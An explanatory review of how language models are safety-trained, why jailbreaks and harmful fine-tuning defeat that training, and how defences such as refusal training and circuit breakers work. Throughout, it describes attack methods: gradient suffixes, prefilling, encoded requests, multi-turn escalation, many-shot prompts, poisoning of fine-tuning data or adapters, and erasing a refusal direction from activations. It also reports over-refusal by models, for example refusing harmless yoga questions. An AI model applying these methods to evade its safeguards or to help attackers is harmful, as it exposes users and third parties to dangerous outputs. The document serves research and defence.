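# Training Language Models to Resist Attacks, and Keeping Them Safe When They Are Fine-Tuned for a Field

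## What are safety alignment, jailbreaks and domain fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Safety alignment is the part of training that makes a model decline harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. Jailbreaks and domain fine-tuning are the two main ways it can fail. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Domain fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on data from one field or task, such as medicine, law or school tutoring, and it can weaken the refusals even when nobody intends it to.

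### From pretraining to a specialised model

Most developers publish little about how they trained their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, released with their data, code and intermediate versions. The models were first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, learning to predict each next token. Shorter stages on mathematics, code and long documents followed. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

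Post-training is meant to close that gap and takes less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. To teach refusal, developers include safety data, which pairs harmful requests with safe responses.

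Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank the model's alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective in its standard form:

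$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The term $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, its state after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift to odd text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless.

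Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

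where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. For a harmful request, the refusal takes the place of $y_w$ and the compliant answer that of $y_l$.

Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that are largely automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measures the safety of the 7-billion-parameter models after each stage, which is possible because every intermediate version is public. It uses SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, with no jailbreaks added. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. In the version for ordinary chat, the rate was 3.0%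 after SFT, rose after DPO, and fell only to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore produced nearly all of the measured safety in this model, and some of it was lost in later training, before any customer changed the weights.

The customer then trains the model further with the same method, SFT. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing power for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, with $W_0+BA$, where $B$ is $d$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $k$, and $r$ is tiny. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r=4$ adjusts about 98,000. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a specialised GPT-3 from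 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can share and swap this smaller file, called an adapter, without copying the model.

### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

A jailbreak works on the input and leaves the weights alone. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{p}\; P_{\theta_0}\big(y\in\mathcal{H}\mid[I;p]\big)$$

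The weights of the safety-trained model, $\theta_0$, stay fixed. The attacker adds text $p$ to a harmful instruction $I$ to form the prompt $[I;p]$. The attacker looks for the $p$ that makes the model most likely to give a reply $y$ in $\mathcal{H}$, the set of replies that supply the harmful help. Many jailbreaks instead rewrite the whole request, for instance by translating it or wrapping it in fiction, in which case the attacker searches over entire prompts.

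For an attack through fine-tuning, Yi and colleagues write

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{atk}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training starts from $\theta_0$ and ends at the new weights $\theta^{*}$. The attacker's dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ contains prompts $x$ and answers $y$, and $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is small when the model assigns the given answer a high probability. The new weights affect every conversation, whereas a jailbreak affects only those that contain it, and the harmful request can then be stated plainly.

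The fine-tuning formula does not include the set $\mathcal{H}$, and training only fits the examples. The wider damage comes from generalisation, when the model also starts to answer harmful requests that were not in the dataset. For such a request $I$, with nothing added to it, a reply from $\mathcal{H}$ is then far more likely under $\theta^{*}$ than under $\theta_0$.

An honest company building an algebra tutor minimises the same formula, with a file of algebra lessons in place of $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{atk}}$. An attack therefore differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in the data and the intent behind it.

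Harmful fine-tuning trains a model on data that include harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on only ten such examples, for less than 20 cents in fees (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). An attacker can also hide the harmful examples among ordinary ones. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuning services, assumes that a percentage $p$ of the examples in the dataset is harmful.

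Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, and Qi and colleagues found that it too can weaken safety, though to a lesser extent. Data with no harmful content can also be used for an attack. In another of their experiments, ten examples with nothing toxic in them trained the model to put obedience above everything else, and it then fulfilled almost any harmful request. A filter that looks for harmful text would let those examples through.

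### How researchers measure safety

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Lower is safer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t\le K \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

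Here $q_i$ is a harmful request, $y_{it}$ is the reply to attempt $t$, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect without a jailbreak. Llama 2 7B, an older open model, gave no harmful answers when they made 50 plain requests once each. When they repeated each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, a model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%.

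The judge matters at least as much. The oldest kind matches phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one that counts an attack as successful when the reply has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases and is not an error message or a block from the provider. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but a reply that doesn't refuse may still give no useful help. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated requests into rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a model judge. They inspected 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

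A model judge reads the request and the reply and grades them. Nguyen and colleagues used the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme that asks whether the reply refuses ($r=1$ if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is ($s$, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is ($c$, from 1 to 5):

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

They counted a score above 0.5 as a success. A refusal always scores 0. A reply with $s=4$ and $c=3$ counts as a success because it scores 0.625, but a vague one with $s=2$ and $c=3$ scores only 0.375.

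Model judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 400 replies. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and grades the reply on each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies. StrongREJECT matched on 89.5%, and HarmBench, a classifier built for this task, on 88.3%. The creators of JADES also made that dataset, which could have favoured it, but JADES also led on a separate set of 330 replies that contained no outright refusals. Judges that ask a model for a single overall verdict did poorly on this second set. When one of them, from JailbreakBench, labelled a reply a successful jailbreak, the human label matched only 64.7% of the time. Small differences in attack success rate between papers that used different judges are probably not worth interpreting.

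Attack success rate also has to be read alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine request that sounds violent. Task accuracy, the share of questions in the specialised field that the model gets right, shows whether a defence has made the model worse at the work it was fine-tuned to do.

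An invented example makes the point. Suppose a company tests three algebra tutors on 100 jailbreak prompts, 100 harmless requests and 100 algebra problems.

| Invented model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B, answers everything | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| C, refuses selectively | 7% | 5% | 80% |

On attack success rate alone, A is perfect. It is also useless, since it has not solved one equation.

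Real models are rarely this extreme, but the two kinds of error can vary independently. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance ($r=-0.032$). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, so a model can keep both rates low. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models came close to saturating older tests of over-refusal, which makes those tests much less useful for newer models.

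### Who is involved, and what each can reach

The developer trains the model, holds the weights and chooses the safety data. A second party, such as a company, hospital or research group, specialises the model. If the developer has published the weights, this party can download them and train the model however it likes, without the developer checking. Otherwise, it uploads a dataset to the developer's fine-tuning service, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer can then screen the data, add safety data or test the result. The user can normally only type prompts and read replies.

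An attacker can be in any of these places. A user's access is enough for a jailbreak, although some methods also need the weights to compute which added tokens will work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access for attacks through fine-tuning. In the most commonly studied case, the attacker can only slip examples into someone else's training data. An attacker who has the weights can edit them directly. An attacker with access to neither the data nor the weights can publish a poisoned adapter on a sharing site and wait for others to download it. The fourth kind of attacker has access only to a fine-tuning service, and can upload a file and observe the resulting model's output.

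Whoever fine-tunes a model may also weaken its safety alignment by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes an aligned model into a chatbot for high school students and takes no precautions, trusting the model's existing alignment. If the fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, students may discover this before the customer does.

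## Why do safety-trained models give in to adversarial prompts?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training, and its account is still a common starting point. The first weakness is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a developer might train a bookshop's chatbot never to reveal the ending of a novel. A customer could then ask it to play a critic who opens every review with the final scene. The chatbot can't both follow this instruction and withhold the ending, and if training rewarded following instructions more strongly, it will reveal the ending.

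Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. Suppose the chatbot's developer wrote all the examples of withheld endings in English, and the customer asks in Welsh. The model understands the question because it learned to read Welsh during pretraining, but its safety training included nothing like it, so the model may answer.

Wei and colleagues turned both ideas into attacks and tried them on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. One attack told GPT-4 to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, and it worked on 22% of the requests. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack told the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25% of the requests, but on none when they inverted the rules. These controls show that the attacks depended on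 the content of the added instructions, since odd extra text alone had little effect.

Wei and colleagues tested mismatched generalisation by writing the requests in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the code. A more capable model understands more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover all of them. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that scale alone would not fix the problem. It would not remove competing objectives either, because the conflict is built into the training objective, which in RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

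Combining attacks made them much stronger. The best combination worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. These models are more than three years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalisation to explain why techniques that a model withstands one at a time might succeed together. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two weaknesses a hypothesis, which seems fair because Wei and colleagues could only observe GPT-4 and Claude from outside.

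### How attackers find the prompts

Many attacks work in a loop that proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the best and updates the method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop to describe several families of attack, which differ in how they produce new prompts and in how much of the target the attacker can see. Some attackers have the model's weights, some see only the probabilities of possible next tokens, and some see only the finished text.

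Gradient-based attacks normally need the weights. They usually add a suffix, a string of tokens that often looks like nonsense, to the end of a harmful request. Ideally the attacker would maximise the probability of any harmful reply, but there are far too many possible replies to optimise over. The usual substitute is a single short opening $a$ in which the model agrees to help:

$$\max_{p}\;\log P_{\theta_0}\big(a\mid[I;p]\big)$$

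The gradient estimates which changes to the added text $p$ would make the opening more likely. Searching this way is slow. By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG, the best-known algorithm of this kind, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a 20-token suffix. The search is also unreliable, because a gradient describes tiny continuous changes, while an attacker can only replace whole tokens.

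An attacking model can search for adversarial prompts in ordinary text, using only the target's replies and a way to score them. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, in which a language model makes variations on the prompts that have scored best so far. Reinforcement learning also updates the attacking model's weights, so that it gets better at writing attacks.

Gradual escalation spreads a harmful request over several turns. Each question looks harmless and builds on the model's previous answer. A person can do this by hand, but automated versions need a judge model to score each reply and guide the next question. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the target model's replies so that the judge scores them incorrectly, while keeping their meaning. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced the attack success rate.

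People also find jailbreaks by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and reported in 2025 that human experts still routinely outperformed automated attacks.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can look inside open models to see what changes when an attack succeeds. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each token it reads, a model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction.

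To find the direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations just after the instruction, at the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

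Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. Averaging smooths out the topic and wording of individual instructions and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. Each layer and position gives one candidate direction, and the researchers kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

Erasing this direction from the activations made the models answer requests that they would otherwise have refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. In Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation,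 but reached 79.9% without it. Refusal in Llama 2 therefore did not depend on this direction alone.

Most scores on general ability tests barely changed, although accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. This suggests that refusal is fairly separate from the model's other abilities. But the method finds the direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm instead of refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which.

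### A separate signal for harm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's signal for harm from its signal for refusal by studying the model's mistakes. The two signals normally appear together because a model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. They can be separated by looking at cases where the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

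At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept was still closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request was grouped with the accepted ones. The model therefore represents harmfulness at the first position and the decision to refuse at the second. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity of these two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

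Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues designed a different test to distinguish their effects. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to produce refusing words whatever the question, while the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request.

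A model can also keep writing a harmful reply while its activations still represent the reply as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted the tokens that normally open a model's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply got longer. Activations at the ordinary words of the reply gave a much weaker signal.

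It is less clear whether there is one harmfulness feature for all kinds of harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post on the Olmo models, reports that different categories of harm have related but distinct directions. It also notes that these directions can reflect superficial cues such as vocabulary, so a direction that works well on one set of prompts may fail on another.

### Is refusal really a single direction?

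The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is probably one of many that can be used to switch refusal off. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later search for other directions that control refusal. In every model tested, the search found cones of them with up to five dimensions, and any direction inside a cone could be used to switch refusal off.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, and requests too vague to answer. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in the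 style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories, such as those that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The single direction is therefore still a good approximation for the refusals that jailbreaks target, though not for refusal in general. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also finds it in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that making a model answer with only the letter of a multiple-choice option suppresses refusal. This resembles competing objectives, since a refusal doesn't fit the required format.

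In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found no evidence that safety occupies its own region of a model, which developers could protect without touching anything else. They identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. Later updates along these directions made mathematics training more useful and harmful training more damaging, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. Removing them from an update trained on mixed data reduced both harm and mathematical accuracy. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced overlapping activations.

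This finding is compatible with the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that switches one behaviour on and off. Such a direction can exist even if the model has no part that contains only safety, which is what Ponkshe and colleagues looked for.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

A third line of research looks at how the model's replies begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by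 changing only the opening.

This seems to be largely what happens. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along harmful replies, and found large differences at the first few tokens and much smaller ones later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence between the two versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 by around the twentieth token.

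Safety-trained models can give in when an attacker writes the first words of their reply and lets them continue, a technique called prefilling. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some commercial services have offered prefilling as a feature.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ score a complete reply from 0 to 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected score once the first $t$ tokens are known. The gradient that training uses to reduce harm is then

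$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$ and the covariance is taken over possible choices of the next token $y_t$. A position contributes only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Suppose a reply opens with a firm refusal and will be harmless whichever words come next. Then $h_t$ no longer varies, the covariance is zero, and training has nothing to adjust at the later positions. Young calls the point after which the harm score is settled the harm horizon.

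The training signal for later tokens is exactly zero only if the early tokens completely determine whether the response is harmful. If they mostly determine it, the signal is weak but not zero. Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for SFT and DPO with a different argument. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so there is little left to learn. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the remaining tokens approach 1. In two Llama models, they rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so the theory describes a tendency more than a strict law.

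There is also evidence that training can affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 3.3 on the paper's scale with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. That even ordinary DPO had some effect there suggests that shallow alignment is a strong default rather than a fixed limit.

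Depth alone may not be enough, though. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, and the model often continued from the passage instead of returning to the refusal. Models tend to continue text consistently, which normally keeps it coherent but works against safety wherever harmful text gets in.

### Which explanation fits which attack

No single explanation covers the attacks found through model-driven search, reinforcement learning and human ingenuity, because these methods can find any weakness the target has. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a successful prompt that presented the request as research for a spy thriller, an idea a person could easily have had. For most other attacks, the evidence points to a more specific explanation.

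Requests in code or rarely used languages are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation. Prefilling works because safety training concentrates on the opening of the response. Gradient-based suffixes work at least partly for the same reason, since attackers optimise them to produce an agreeable first phrase. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B. The refusal direction stayed strong when they added a random suffix, but fell to about the level of a harmless request when they added the adversarial one. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the adversarial suffix. This was a single suffix on a small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

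Role play and persuasion are usually examples of competing objectives, in which the harmfulness signal can remain while the refusal signal disappears. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses only the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2 it caught 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. Experiments in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) indicate that models often refuse without reasoning about why a request is harmful, which may explain why disguised requests get through. But the harmfulness signal doesn't survive every attack. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts its reply.

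Gradual escalation appears to weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied Crescendo, a well-known attack of this type, on a Llama 3 8B model with a defence called circuit breakers, which trains the model to disrupt its own internal representation of harmful content. The defence's creators had reported that single-prompt attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, but automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time.

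To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, using only single-turn examples. They then took the final harmful reply from five successful attack conversations and, keeping the reply fixed, varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. The more turns it saw, the fewer of the reply's tokens the classifiers labelled harmful. A single earlier exchange often caused a sharp drop. Pasting the whole conversation into one prompt gave almost the same result, so the accumulated context seems to matter more than who wrote it.

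Many-shot jailbreaks have a similar effect. They fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before making the real request. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tracks how the activation of the same harmful request changes in two open models as the number of examples grows. The activation sat among those of harmful requests after one example, but had moved fully to the harmless side after 16. Strengthening the link between the harm signal and refusal would probably do little against such attacks, because the examples have already removed the signal.

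## How are models trained to resist adversarial prompts?

Ordinary safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with good refusals, but does little to prepare it for disguised ones. Some other methods disturb the model's activations during training in ways that an attack might, while others teach the model to reason about written safety rules. The most demanding methods train the model against a second model, or against itself, with new attacks in every round.

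### Refusal training on fixed data

Standard refusal training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safety data. For a harmful request $q$ and a safe reply $r$, it minimises $-\log P_\theta(r\mid q)$. Nearly every safe reply in such data opens with the refusal, so the model is almost never trained to refuse later in a reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls this refusal position bias. Under six types of attack, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 478 times within the first five tokens of its reply and only twice after that point.

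The paper's remedy, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), adds a harmful reply $\hat r$ to each training example and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

The first term puts the opening $k$ tokens of the harmful reply in front of the safe one. Since $k$ is random, the model learns to switch to a safe reply at many different points, but each example trains only one switch. The second term raises the probability that the next token is "sorry" at every position in the harmful reply, so a 200-token reply trains the model to stop at 200 positions. Neither term rewards the harmful tokens themselves, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

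The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe replies, and a Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful ones. They mixed these with 60,000 ordinary instructions and trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on the result. The six attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average with standard refusal training and 8.8% with DeRTa. Scores for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed. When applied to Meta's own safety-trained version of the model, DeRTa cut the success rate from 34.9% to 2.2%.

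Most of the benefit came from the "sorry" term. One attack asks the model to complete a piece of code, and the harmful request emerges only as the model writes the code. This attack succeeded 86.0% of the time after standard training and 88.0% after training with harmful openings alone. The "sorry" term alone cut the rate to 28.0%, and both terms together cut it to 21.5%. The harmful openings did help against another attack, which strips out the chat formatting so that the model simply continues the text. They cut its success rate from 95.0% to 25.0%.

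DeRTa also made the model refuse far too many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, over-refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought it back to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose to 13.2%. The model was tested on the remaining XSTest prompts, so the fix may work less well on other kinds of borderline requests.

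Better training data can help even when the loss function stays the same. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write three replies to each prompt: a constructive safe one, an unfiltered one and a flat refusal. They paired each type with its own random string in the system prompt and trained on all three with plain SFT. With the string for constructive replies, the model's safety score fell by 3.8% under attack, compared with an average of 21.5% for other open models. However, anyone who learned the string for unfiltered replies could switch them on.

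### Training on internal activations

Models can be trained to refuse real attacks generated during training. R2D2 does this by optimising GCG suffixes throughout training, but it takes a lot of computation and gives narrow protection. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested a Mistral 7B model trained this way. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, but PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt in ordinary language, succeeded 59.9% of the time.

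Zou and colleagues observe that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply, so it may be easier to target the model's internal representation of harmful replies than to anticipate every prompt. Their circuit breakers need one dataset of harmful text and another of text the model should keep processing as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For models that already refuse well, the harmful set omits the requests and keeps only the harmful replies. This leaves the existing refusals alone and trains the circuit breaker for cases where an attacker has already got past them.

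Let $h_0(x)$ be the activations of the frozen original model on text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. For harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\big\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The first loss reaches zero when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, so that the model can no longer use its old representation to continue the harmful reply. The second loss penalises changes to the activations on ordinary text. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ at the start and equal weights by the end. It updates only a LoRA adapter. When the finished model starts on a harmful reply, it tends to break off into a refusal or incoherent text.

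The average success rate across plain requests and nine attacks on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The rate for prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, as one would hope from a method that acts on the reply. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, only fell from 8.05 to 8.00. None of the nine attacks escalated gradually over several turns, and attacks of that type later often got past this defence.

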